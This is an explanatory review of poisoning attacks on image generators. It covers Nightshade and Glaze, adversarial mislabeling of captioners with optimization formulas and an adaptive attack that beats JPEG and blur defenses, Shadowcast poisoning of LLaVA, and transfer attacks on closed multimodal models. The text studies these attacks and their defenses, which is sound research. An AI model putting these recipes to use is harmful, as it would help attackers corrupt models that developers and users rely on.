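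One likely reason for the poor quality is that the model has only partly replaced one concept with another. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues point out that a generator's output is continuous, so a small shift in what the model has learned produces a blend of the old and the new. A generator can draw an animal that is part dog and part cat, whereas a classifier has to choose one label.

The team also plotted the cross-attention weights for the attacked word to see how the poison changed the links between words and pictures inside the model. In the clean model, the highest weights followed the outline of the object that the word names. After poisoning, they followed the outline of the destination object. The maps don't prove that the poison acted mainly on the cross-attention layers, because a model that has learned to draw a cat for "dog" would probably link the word to the cat's outline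 wherever in the model the change had occurred.

### Longer prompts and two attacks at once

People rarely ask a generator for just "a dog", so Shan and colleagues tested prompts that placed the attacked concept in a new setting, showed it from behind, changed its color or asked for it in a particular painter's style. The attack's success rate stayed between 89% and 91% across all of these. The extra words evidently did little to help the model recover the original meaning. The attack also affects related words such as "puppy", so avoiding the attacked word may not help a user either.

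Different attackers may also poison the same model without knowing about one another. To test whether their attacks would interfere, the team poisoned both "dog" and "fantasy art" in one model, each with its own destination concept. When a prompt contained both, the model replaced both the animal and the style in the same picture.

This combination favors the attackers because one concept is an object and the other is a style, so the model can change the subject and the way it is drawn separately. Two attacks on "dog" with different destinations would be harder to combine because, by the team's reasoning about consistency, they should weaken each other.

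### How Glaze differs

Glaze uses almost the same formula as Nightshade, but is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to imitate one artist's style. According to Shan and colleagues, such fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

The main technical difference between Glaze and Nightshade is the anchor. Glaze makes its anchor by running the artist's own picture through a style-transfer model, which might repaint a watercolor of a harbor as a Van Gogh oil painting of the same harbor. It then alters the original so that the encoder's output moves toward its output for the repainted version. The two pictures have the same content, so nearly all of the permitted change goes into the style. Nightshade's anchor is a separate picture of a different object, so the alteration has to move the encoder's output toward different content. In the published tests, Glaze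 also had a tighter limit on visible change, with an LPIPS of 0.05, and used 500 steps, which took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a Titan RTX.

In the Glaze experiments, the team imitated four working artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pictures, and 195 historical artists, with 30 pictures each. They fine-tuned a model on 80% of an artist's pictures, then asked artists to compare the imitations with the originals. For the working artists on Stable Diffusion 2.1, raters judged that the model had failed to capture the style in 4.6% of cases without Glaze and 94.3% with it. On DALL-E-mega, an open model with a different design, the figure rose from 31.9% to 97.4%.

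In these tests, all of the roughly 20 to 27 images in the artist's fine-tuning set were altered. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, 87.2% of the artists surveyed still rated the protection successful. Nightshade works with a far smaller share of altered pictures, at most 0.2% in the tests with up to 200 poison samples and 100,000 training pairs, but it needs more of them in total.

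Glaze performs poorly at Nightshade's task of corrupting a concept in a general model. When Shan and colleagues adapted it for this, it needed about 800 samples, which would be 0.08% of a 1-million-pair training set or 0.8% of a 100,000-pair update. Glaze was built to change a picture's style while leaving its subject alone. It probably also benefits less from consistency among its anchor images, because each is a repainted version of a different original and keeps that original's composition.

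Artists can use both Nightshade and Glaze on the same picture, but the alterations partly interfere with each other. The University of Chicago advises running Nightshade first.

### Independent tests

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) found in *LightShed* that software can detect Nightshade's altered pictures and remove the alterations. Their work doesn't show how much damage the pictures do if a model is trained on them. The main evidence on this still comes from the team that invented the attack. No outside team seems to have published a full replication, which would involve updating a general model on tens of thousands of image-caption pairs that include a small number of Nightshade samples.

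The closest independent test of Nightshade found almost no effect, but under very different conditions. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a way to hide unwanted behavior in LoRA add-on files and compared it with several earlier attacks, including Nightshade. They adapted the earlier attacks to LoRA training sets of 50 samples, 10 of them (20%) poisoned. The goal was to plant a phishing link, a brand logo, sexual content or gore in the generated images.

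Nightshade succeeded in 0% of images for phishing links and gore, 1% for sexual content and 6% for the logo. Even the 6% is weak evidence that the poison worked, because unpoisoned add-ons produced the logo in 4% of images.

Nightshade replaces one concept with another, but Chen and colleagues measured how often specific content appeared, so their result isn't a failed replication. If the attack had left the model unable to draw sportswear but had not added the logo, they would have counted it as a failure. They also used ten samples, fewer than the smallest number in the table above, although these made up a much larger share of the data. The other earlier attacks in the comparison did no better than 7.4%, which suggests that the setting was the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues blame the small amount of data and the limited capacity of LoRA's extra matrices, and say that attacks designed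 for full fine-tuning on large datasets are not directly comparable.

Hobbyists have also reported that Nightshade fails. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models* (2024), a community article on Hugging Face, states that Nightshade images do not harm a LoRA. It includes no success rates, sample counts or description of the training runs, so it is weak evidence. It also wrongly describes the attack as an attempt to fool captioning software, when the optimization targets the image encoder.

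The article raises a reasonable question about how to test Nightshade. The Nightshade team at the University of Chicago recommends using the original latent diffusion training code. It advises against LoRA and DreamBooth, another method of fine-tuning on a few pictures, because they are meant for small-scale fine-tuning. The article calls this distinction a fabrication and argues that LoRA and full fine-tuning should have the same effect. The results from Chen and colleagues give the Nightshade team some support, since every attack designed for full training did badly when adapted to LoRA, but they don't settle the question. A direct test would train a LoRA and a full model on the same poisoned pictures and count how often each still drew a dog.

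For now, an artist worried about someone training a LoRA on their portfolio has little reason to rely on Nightshade. The team's results concern general models trained on pictures from many sources, and they designed a different tool, Glaze, to protect individual artists from imitation.

The evidence is also limited to older generators. All four targets were models or designs from 2022 and 2023, and none used the diffusion transformers that have since replaced the U-Net in leading generators. Many newer systems still have the encoder Nightshade requires, which turns pictures into latents before the main network learns from them, so the attack may work on them too. But the 50 to 200 samples that were enough for the older models are not a reliable guide to how many newer ones would require.

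## How far a poisoned concept spreads to other words, other models and later training

Poisoning "dog" does more harm if it also affects related words such as "puppy", if the same batch of poison works on more than one model, and if the damage survives later training. Shan and colleagues tested all three possibilities, and their evidence is strongest for the spread to related words and weakest for persistence through large later updates.

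### Related words

Bleed-through is damage to concepts that the attacker didn't target. To measure it, Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in SDXL and then tested about 2,000 concepts, grouped by how far their text vectors lay from the poisoned concept's. The table gives the average share of images that failed to show the requested concept, as judged by CLIP. The three amounts of poison are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of an update on 100,000 pairs.

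| Distance from the attacked concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the attacked concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3.0 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3.0 to 6.0 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6.0 to 9.0 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9.0 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no sign of damage to the most distant 96% of concepts, since clean models also fail up to 8% of the time on the team's standard test. For the 70 or so closer concepts, the average failure rate, weighted by the number of concepts in each row, rises from about 35% with 100 poison samples to 64% with 300. Beyond 200 samples, extra poison has little further effect on the attacked concept and mainly damages its neighbors.

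Poisoning the word "dog" also changes how the model responds to "puppy", probably because the text encoder gives the two words similar vectors and the denoising network uses many of the same weights to respond to both. For the same reason, clean pictures of puppies can protect the word "dog" from poison.

The effect fades gradually with distance from the poisoned concept. If semantic frequency uses the same distance scale, its limit of 4.8 excludes words at 6.0 to 9.0, yet the model failed on those words more than half the time with 300 poison samples. Semantic frequency is therefore a simplification, because words just beyond the limit also share some of what the model has learned.

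Because the poison also affects related words, a company running a poisoned generator would find it hard to hide the damage by automatically rewriting users' prompts. If it replaced "dog" with "big puppy", the prompt would still fail because "puppy" is too close to "dog". Adding more words doesn't help much either. When researchers inserted the attacked concept into 20 prompts from Midjourney's showcase, each more than 30 words long, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

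An attacker can also widen the damage by choosing captions differently. Nightshade normally uses captions that contain the attacked word. In a variant, Shan and colleagues chose from the LAION-5B captions whose vectors were closest to the concept, whether or not they contained the word, so some poisoned captions named neighboring concepts. With 200 samples, the failure rate for concepts at distances of 3.0 to 6.0 from the attacked one rose from 79% to 90%. With 100 samples, the rate at 6.0 to 9.0 rose from 22% to 32%. But the success rate on the attacked concept itself fell by one or two percentage points, and concepts beyond 9.0 were still unaffected.

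### Artists' names

Distance between text vectors doesn't capture every association. "A dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart by this measure, but fantasy art often includes dragons. Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL with 200 samples, about 0.2% of the update. The model then also produced damaged pictures for "a painting by Michael Whelan", who is a well-known fantasy artist. Its imitations of Van Gogh were largely unaffected.

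A larger test covered 195 artists associated with 28 styles. The team poisoned each style and then asked the models for paintings by its artists without naming the style, such as "a painting by Picasso" after an attack on "cubism". Across the four models, the success rate on artists' names was 77% to 81% with 100 poison samples, 91% to 96% with 200 and 96% to 99% with 300. These rates are close to those for the attacked concepts.

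The model probably learned Whelan's name from fantasy pictures, so it associates the name and the genre with many of the same visual features. The effect doesn't seem to depend on CLIP's text encoder. DeepFloyd encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained only on text, and its results were much the same as the other models'.

The results for artists' names don't include a rate for clean models, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Picasso painted in several styles, and a clean model that imitated one of his early portraits might count as failing to produce cubism. But that can't explain why the rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points as the team added poison.

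Artists who use Nightshade to poison a style can also affect imitations of other artists who work in it. Some of those artists would welcome the protection, but anyone can poison the style without their consent.

### Poison crafted on a different model

An attacker who can't get the victim's image encoder has to make the poison with a surrogate model and hope that it transfers (also works on the victim's model). Shan and colleagues tested every pairing of their four models with 200 poison samples each time, which is 0.02% of the from-scratch model's training data and about 0.2% of the data in an update. The table shows success rates as measured by CLIP.

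| Model used to craft the poison | Victim: from-scratch model | Victim: Stable Diffusion V2 | Victim: SDXL | Victim: DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion V2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The attack's average success rate is 91% when the poison is crafted on the same model it targets and about 83% when the models differ. The lowest rate, 72%, came from using the small from-scratch model to attack SDXL. Poison crafted on SDXL did best, at 85% to 91%. The team suggests that SDXL, as the better generator, picks up image features that other models also rely on. If so, the strongest open model available would be the best surrogate for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model.

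SDXL was also the hardest model to attack with poison made using a different model. Poison from the other three models succeeded 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 91% for poison made using SDXL itself. Even 72% is far above the 8% that a clean model might score, but the lower success rate could matter to an attacker who gets only a few samples into the training data.

### Why the image encoder matters

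Two generators with the same frozen encoder convert an altered dog picture into the same latent, provided their trainers crop and resize it in the same way. The alteration then carries over in full, even if the denoising networks are quite different. The only remaining question is how much poisoned data it takes to override what each network has already learned about dogs.

Separately trained encoders can also respond alike, because they all learn to compress and rebuild pictures. Encoders trained for other tasks may respond differently. Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade's alterations had little effect on the models that trainers use to check whether a picture matches its caption. They suggest that those models rely more on a picture's general content than on its fine detail.

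The clearest evidence that the encoder matters comes from an experiment that replaced it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, made Stable Diffusion's encoder less sensitive to small alterations. For each training picture, they searched for the slight pixel change that would most distort the rebuilt picture, then adjusted the encoder so that the changed picture would still be rebuilt as the original. Another term in the training loss kept the new latents close to the old ones so that an existing denoising network could still use them. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures.

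They then fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic pictures that included Nightshade samples, once with the standard encoder and once with the hardened one. They counted an attack as successful if the CLIP score between a generated picture and its prompt fell below 0.25. The attack worked on the model with the standard encoder even when few of the pictures were poisoned, but the model with the hardened encoder resisted it, including in a test with 100 poison samples (about 1% of the data) and visible alterations. In the published examples, an attack meant to make prompts for "cake" produce a car failed against the hardened encoder.

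The two runs differed mainly in their encoder, which strongly suggests that Nightshade works through the encoder. The paper's main text doesn't specify which encoder the poison was crafted against. If it was the standard one, an attacker might do better by downloading the hardened encoder and crafting new poison for it.

The standard-encoder run is also a closer independent match to the original Nightshade experiments than the LoRA comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which the attack almost never worked. The run updated a general model in the ordinary way and measured whether the model still drew what the prompt described. However, it used only 10,000 pictures, a tenth of the number that Shan and colleagues describe in their main text.

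### Which encoders the transfer test compared

The Nightshade paper doesn't identify the encoder in each of its four models, so readers can't confirm that every pairing in its transfer table involved different encoders. Most pairings probably did. SDXL's retrained encoder differs from the one in Stable Diffusion V2, and the from-scratch model follows the training setup of Rombach and colleagues, who built several autoencoders with different degrees of compression. The success rates of 72% to 90% between models would then be real transfer.

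Poison crafted on SDXL succeeded 90% of the time on DeepFloyd, as often as poison crafted on DeepFloyd itself. This is the most puzzling case because DeepFloyd has no latent encoder. It generates pixels directly, starting with a 64×64 picture that further networks enlarge. Nightshade's formula requires an encoder whose output the attacker can shift, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced it in DeepFloyd. Shrinking a 512×512 picture to 64×64 also merges each block of 64 pixels into one, which should remove much of a fine alteration.

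Other research suggests a lower figure. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes small experiments on DreamBooth in which the researchers altered the latents directly, so the attack bypassed the encoder and acted only on the U-Net. The attack became much weaker. The researchers concluded that the encoder is the vulnerable part of a latent diffusion model and that the U-Net is very robust.

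Those experiments tested alterations meant to spoil fine-tuning, whereas Nightshade replaces one concept with another, so they don't refute the DeepFloyd result. But they do make it the result in the transfer table that most needs replication. Until someone replicates it, the table is better evidence about latent diffusion models than about generators that work on pixels.

### Newer encoders and diffusion transformers

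Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer in place of the tested models' U-Net, and their encoders keep 16 numbers at each position instead of four. The transformer alone shouldn't stop Nightshade, since it also learns from latents. The new encoders are a more likely obstacle for poison crafted on older models. An attacker could get around this by downloading the newer encoder and crafting fresh poison with it, but not if the company keeps its encoder private.

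The experiments described so far don't show whether this would work. Lee and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer with both the standard and the hardened encoder, but only to compare image quality, and they report no poisoning test on it. For their 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues trained their LoRA files on DreamShaper, a community model based on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Nightshade's poor results there aren't evidence that newer architectures resist the attack.

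A cheap first check would require no training. Suppose that $E'$ is the newer model's encoder, $x$ a dog picture, $\delta$ the alteration crafted on an older model and $x_a$ the cat anchor. The following ratio, which isn't taken from these papers, measures how far the alteration moves the dog's latent toward the cat's:

$$r = 1-\frac{\lVert E'(x+\delta)-E'(x_a)\rVert_2}{\lVert E'(x)-E'(x_a)\rVert_2}$$

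If $r$ is close to 1, the newer encoder gives the altered dog almost the same latent as the cat, and the poison has a good chance of working. If $r$ is close to 0, the alteration has brought the latent no closer to the cat's, and the model would mostly learn what dogs actually look like. A researcher could calculate $r$ for thousands of pictures in an afternoon before deciding whether an expensive training run is worthwhile.

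Whether a new architecture learns from wrong captions is an easier question than whether altered pictures work on it. Any competent encoder will represent a picture of a cat captioned "dog" as a cat, so there is no alteration that could fail to transfer. The attack then depends on how heavily the model relies on its captions and how many correctly captioned pictures of dogs it was trained on. Researchers have trained FLUX on pictures with wrong captions, but such a test can't show whether Nightshade's altered pictures would work on it.

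To answer both questions, a researcher could update copies of the same new model on three versions of the data: ordinary dog pictures, Nightshade's altered dog pictures, and the cat anchors with dog captions. If the mislabeled cats changed what the model drew but the altered dogs didn't, the alteration would be the problem. If neither did, the model would have needed more poison or a different kind.

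### After the poison stops

Shan and colleagues also considered an attacker who stops publishing poison once the attack has worked. They poisoned Stable Diffusion V2 with 500 samples, then continued training it on clean pairs chosen at random from LAION-5B. The attack's success rate fell as they added clean data, but it was still 84% after 200,000 clean pairs.

Few of the clean training pairs would have been about the attacked concept. The estimates below, which aren't in the paper, assume that "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions and "alien" in 0.0087%, as in LAION-Aesthetic.

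| Clean pairs after the attack | Captions with "dog" | Captions with "alien" |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 | 17 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 870 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 8,700 |

After 200,000 clean pairs, the model would have trained on only about 200 new pictures captioned "dog", fewer than the 500 poison samples. Concept sparsity lets the original attack work with few poison samples, and it also slows recovery because most random clean data is about other concepts.

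An update on many millions of pairs would be a much harder test for the poison. By the 2% rule, which comes from a different setting and gives only a rough idea of the scale, 500 poison samples are enough to overcome about 25,000 related clean pictures. An update would need roughly 15 million pairs to include that many pictures of an average concept. The poison would probably lose its effect sooner, because the rule describes training on poison and clean pictures together. Here the update contains no poison, and each new dog picture moves the model further from what the poison taught it.

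Large developers do train on this scale. The 515,000 steps of continued training behind Stable Diffusion v1-2, with 2,048 pictures in each, add up to about a billion picture views. The 84% figure doesn't show that a single attack with 500 samples could survive that much clean training, and no experiment here shows how quickly its effect would disappear. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, also matters. Trainers often lower it late in training, which would help preserve old poison along with everything else the model has learned.

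The result matters more directly to small companies and hobbyists who build on public models. If a public model was poisoned before its release, further training on 100,000 or 200,000 general pictures would probably leave much of the damage in place. More specialized training might repair part of it. The maker of a pet-portrait app who trained on 50,000 clean dog pictures would probably restore "dog", and "puppy" should recover somewhat too because the words are related. But the same pictures would do little to repair a poisoned "fantasy art".

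A developer who notices the problem can go back to an earlier version of the model, but loses any useful training since then. The attacker has no particular reason to stop, and poisoned pictures that stay online can also enter the next scrape. Every update that includes them would damage the model again.

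## Poisoning through machine-written captions

Nightshade pairs an altered picture of a dog with the word "dog", so Shan and colleagues tested what happens when a trainer replaces every caption in the dataset with a machine-written one. They used BLIP, an early captioning model, on data with 300 poison samples per concept. Those samples made up 0.03% of the 1 million pairs used to train one model from scratch and 0.3% of the 100,000 pairs used to update SDXL. The attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points on both models.

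The new captions made little difference because Nightshade's alterations target the generator's image encoder and have little effect on captioning models. BLIP usually mentioned a dog or something related, which was enough for the attack to work. Recaptioning should defeat an ordinary dirty-label attack, however. If an attacker captions a picture of a cat "dog", the captioning model replaces that with something like "a cat on a windowsill", and the generator trains on a correct caption.

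The BLIP result may overstate how well Nightshade survives re-captioning today. BLIP writes short captions, so the attacked word still makes up much of the text. Newer captioners often write a whole paragraph, which could spread a poisoned image's effect across the other concepts in the caption. Nightshade uses captions that are mostly about one concept to avoid this.

### Why developers rewrite captions

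Web captions often describe their images poorly. In examples from *MONET* (2026), an open training dataset, some captions don't mention what is in the picture and others describe something unrelated. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Segalis and Valevski (2023) used a captioning model to rewrite a dataset's captions, then trained Stable Diffusion on the result. The FID, for which lower is better, fell from 17.87 to 14.84, and human raters recorded a 64.3% improvement in how faithfully the model followed prompts.

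Most developers have since switched to machine-written captions too. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the training data of 13 well-known generators. Three, including SDXL and FLUX, had no usable documentation. Of the other ten, the two oldest used web captions, and the eight from DALL-E 3 onward used captions from vision-language models (language models that also take in images). OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, and the developers of the other six models used public ones.

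Better captions have become one of the main ways to improve a generator. Wu, Yang and colleagues, who surveyed the frontier models, argue that caption quality now sets the limit on what a model can do, because architectures and computing budgets have become similar. *i1* (2026), an openly documented generator, was trained with five captions for each picture, all written by the same captioner. Its developers cropped each picture before captioning it, so that the text wouldn't mention anything missing from the training image.

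### Outside text that still gets in

Re-captioning doesn't always remove the attacker's control over the text. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) captioned a billion images using a prompt that included each picture's alt text and the title of its web page. The prompt instructed the captioner to use this text as a guide, but to leave out anything it couldn't tell with certainty from the picture. The captioner for Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) also receives information that came with the picture, which helps it name public figures, landmarks and events correctly.

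Some developers keep part of the original text. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three groups of training pairs: one with web captions, one with machine-written captions and one that combines the two. The web captions supply facts that the captioner often lacks, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the successor model's "knowledge captions", which add background information about a picture, but doesn't give the source of that information.

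Rare names may therefore remain open to dirty-label attacks. Captioners are least able to supply these names, which also have the fewest clean pictures. An attacker could, for example, publish many pictures of one orchid under the name of another. Qwen-Image's developers filter out web captions that match their pictures poorly, but an automatic filter might well accept the wrong orchid name. These reports don't test such an attack.

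### Making a captioner describe something else

For common words, an attacker can instead make the captioner write the false caption. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, from the University of Chicago group behind Nightshade, call this adversarial mislabeling. A vision-language model's image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which the language part of the model uses to write a description. The attack alters the picture so that its vectors resemble those of a different picture.

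Suppose the attacker wants the word "cat" to produce statues. The attacker takes a picture of a statue, $x_s$, and a picture of a cat, $x_c$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the statue picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x_s+\delta),\,\phi(x_c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \tfrac{16}{255}$$

Here $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder and $D$ is the distance between its outputs. The limit allows each color value to change by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People still see a statue, but the captioner describes a cat. The generator then trains on a picture of a statue captioned "cat", just as in a dirty-label attack.

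Nightshade would instead alter the picture of the cat, but the captioner would still correctly write "cat". A Nightshade attacker needs an encoder that resembles the generator's, while a mislabeling attacker needs one that resembles the captioner's. If several developers use the same public captioner, one picture altered to fool it could poison all their models, whatever their architecture.

### How often captioners were wrong

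Wu and colleagues counted a picture as mislabeled only if its caption contained the attacked word ("cat"), did not contain the word for what the picture really showed ("statue"), and had a higher CLIP score with the cat picture than with the original statue picture.

The first tests covered three public captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, on pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection with many high-resolution photographs. For each collection, the tests used 25 pairs of concepts drawn from the 100 most common. The attacker had access to the captioner's own encoder in these tests.

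Pictures made this way worked on a different captioner less than 1% of the time. The team then optimized each picture against eight public image encoders at once, so that the change would work on models the attacker couldn't inspect. The last column of the table shows the results, including two commercial services.

| Captioner | Attacker has its encoder, LAION-Aesthetics | Attacker has its encoder, Photo-Concept-Bucket | Attacker uses eight public encoders |
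|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | – | – | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | – | – | 45% |

The last column probably overstates how well the attack works. It covers only four pairs of concepts, which the team chose because they were the easiest to mislabel. LLaVA also uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, and the set of eight included all four CLIP encoders of that type, so LLaVA wasn't really an unfamiliar model. The 19% result for CogVLM shows how much less effective the attack can be when the captioner's encoder differs more from those the attacker used.

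Asking for a different kind of caption offered little protection. The team gave CogVLM five prompts, ranging from one that asked for as few words as possible to one that asked for the most detailed caption. The false captions matched the cat picture 94% to 98% as well as its own caption did. Using one captioner to write five captions per picture, as in *i1*, would therefore probably produce five false captions for a poisoned picture.

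An attacker can also check the pictures before publishing them. Microsoft charges $0.60 per 1,000 captions and Google charges $1.50, and the attack needs about five queries per picture. Both companies received the findings before publication, and Microsoft replied that the findings had no security impact.

### Training generators on the false captions

The second half of the experiment tested whether the mislabeled pictures change what a generator draws. Wu and colleagues attacked 25 concepts at once in each model, using only pictures that the captioner had mislabeled. They trained every model for 5,000 steps. The table compares the attack with a dirty-label version, in which they put false captions on unaltered pictures.

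| Generator | Training pairs | Poison samples per concept | Share for each concept | Total poison share | Success, mislabeled by captioner | Success, false captions added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch | about 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 97% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, updated | 12,500 | 125 | 1% | 25% | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL, updated | 12,500 | 125 | 1% | 25% | 94% | 93% |
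| FLUX, updated | 12,500 | 125 | 1% | 25% | 99% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues measured success with CLIP, as in the Nightshade tests, and a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about 9%. The team generated only ten pictures per concept, or 250 per model, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The published SDXL examples often show the destination concept clearly. In one attack, prompts for a cow produced sunflowers. The FLUX result suggests that diffusion transformers have no special protection against false captions.

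The total poison share of 25% is far higher than an outsider could expect in a large web dataset. The training runs also repeated a small set of pictures many times. Over 5,000 steps, training used each picture about 26 times for FLUX, with a batch size of 64, and about 102 times for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a batch size of 256. A large training run would probably use each poison sample far fewer times.

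The attack needed fewer poisoned samples than ordinary mislabeling, but not a smaller share of each concept's training data. Shan and colleagues' dirty-label experiment had similar success rates at about the same shares. Wu and colleagues found that their altered pictures were more effective than ordinary dirty-label samples on Stable Diffusion 2.1, perhaps because the alterations raise the training loss, which causes larger changes to the weights. The advantage almost disappeared on SDXL and FLUX.

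Smaller amounts of poison also worked. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate was 58% with 25 poison samples per concept and 82% with 50. If the training set stayed at 12,500 pairs, 25 samples for each of 25 concepts made up 5% of it.

An attacker needs extra pictures because the captioner will label some correctly. Getting 125 mislabeled pictures takes about 137 at CogVLM's 91% mislabeling rate and about 300 at Microsoft's 42%. The attacker can publish fewer by testing the pictures first and releasing only those that work. The team did this with the two commercial services and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. The poison succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The "over 73%" in the paper's abstract for attacks on commercial captioners refers to the poisoned generators. The captioners themselves mislabeled fewer than half of the pictures.

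### Defenses and what they cost

A trainer can blur or compress a copy of each picture before captioning it, then train on the original. This is cheap and at first worked well. The team tested it with CogVLM and the four easiest pairs of concepts, then designed an adaptive attack that allowed for JPEG compression. It adds an approximation of the compression to the optimization, along with a term that makes CLIP rate the false caption as a good match:

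$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(\mathrm{JPEG}(x_s+\delta)),\,\phi(x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(x_s+\delta,\,C_c)$$

Here $C_c$ is the caption of the cat picture, $\mathrm{sim}$ the CLIP score and $\alpha$ the weight given to it.

| Change before captioning | Mislabeled, basic attack | Mislabeled, adaptive attack | Poison success, basic attack | Poison success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
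| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The adaptive attacker knew exactly which defenses the trainer used, which is a generous assumption, but an attacker may not need to know. The captioner still mislabeled 70% to 83% of the pictures optimized against eight encoders, even though they weren't specially made to withstand these changes.

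Filtering the finished pairs had similar problems. At a setting that also discarded 5% of clean pairs, a filter for poor image quality caught 6% of the poison and a filter for odd captions caught 1%. A filter for high training loss caught 45%. A filter for how well the picture and caption match caught all of the basic poison but only 6% of the adaptive poison.

The most effective defense was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to rebuild it without the alteration. It cut the adaptive attack's mislabeling rate to 1.7%. But it also removed so much detail that captions of clean pictures became worse. Their average CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and a trainer using a common cutoff of 0.2 would discard over a quarter of the dataset. A generator trained on captions of purified clean pictures drew no birds when asked for two small birds on rocks.

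DiffPure is also slow. Purifying 50,000 pictures on one Titan RTX graphics card took more than 26 days, or about 45 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million pictures would take about 1.25 million GPU-hours. By comparison, Z-Image's entire training took a reported 314,000 GPU-hours on much faster H800 cards. The gap would be smaller on equal hardware, but purification would still require a lot of computation.

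Using several captioners gave mixed results. Nvidia trained its image generator SANA on captions from several models, choosing among them at random but favoring those with higher CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues copied this system with their three captioners. At the most random setting, the adaptive attack's mislabeling rate fell to 38%, close to the one in three expected if only one captioner was wrong, but the poison still succeeded 60% of the time. When the system always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, the mislabeling rate rose to 99%, because the attacker had designed the pictures to give the false caption a high score.

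### Poisoned captioners

An attacker could also poison the captioner's training data. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 picture-text pairs with poison samples added. Each poison sample paired accurate text about Joe Biden with a picture of him, altered so that LLaVA's encoder encoded it like a picture of Donald Trump. With 50 poison samples, about 1.4% of the data, the model identified new pictures of Trump as Biden more than 95% of the time. A similar attack made it confuse two dashboard warning lights more than 80% of the time.

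A captioner poisoned this way could mislabel every picture of the attacked concept, including those the attacker never touched. Xu and colleagues didn't train a generator on the false descriptions, and their fine-tuning set was small. Poisoning a captioner that learns from a much larger dataset could take many more samples.

### Whether better captioners would help

More capable captioners make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they still seem vulnerable to altered pictures. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), an attack on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. The strongest earlier attack averaged about 45% on the same models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026)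 reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, its attack succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 4% to 5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 12% to 15% on Claude Opus 4.6. A poisoner probably doesn't need such a close match, since a caption with the word "cat" and no mention of the statue can do damage even if the background is wrong. But a description that only vaguely suggests a cat might not be enough, so the higher rates may overstate the number of usable poison samples.

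An attacker may also be able to reuse one alteration across many pictures. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes a single pattern that makes captioning models produce a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time, whichever picture it is applied to. Reusing a pattern would take the attacker less work, but a trainer might also find it more easily.

Re-captioning therefore blocks the simplest attack on common words, but makes the whole dataset depend on the captioner, especially when one public model writes nearly all the captions. For the larger version of *BLIP3-o* (2025), a model that both interprets and generates images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote detailed captions for about 55 million pictures. An attacker can download that captioner and test poisoned images on it as often as they like. If the captioner is private, the attacker has to develop the poison on other models and rely on it transferring, which sharply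 reduced the success rate on CogVLM but less so on the other models tested.

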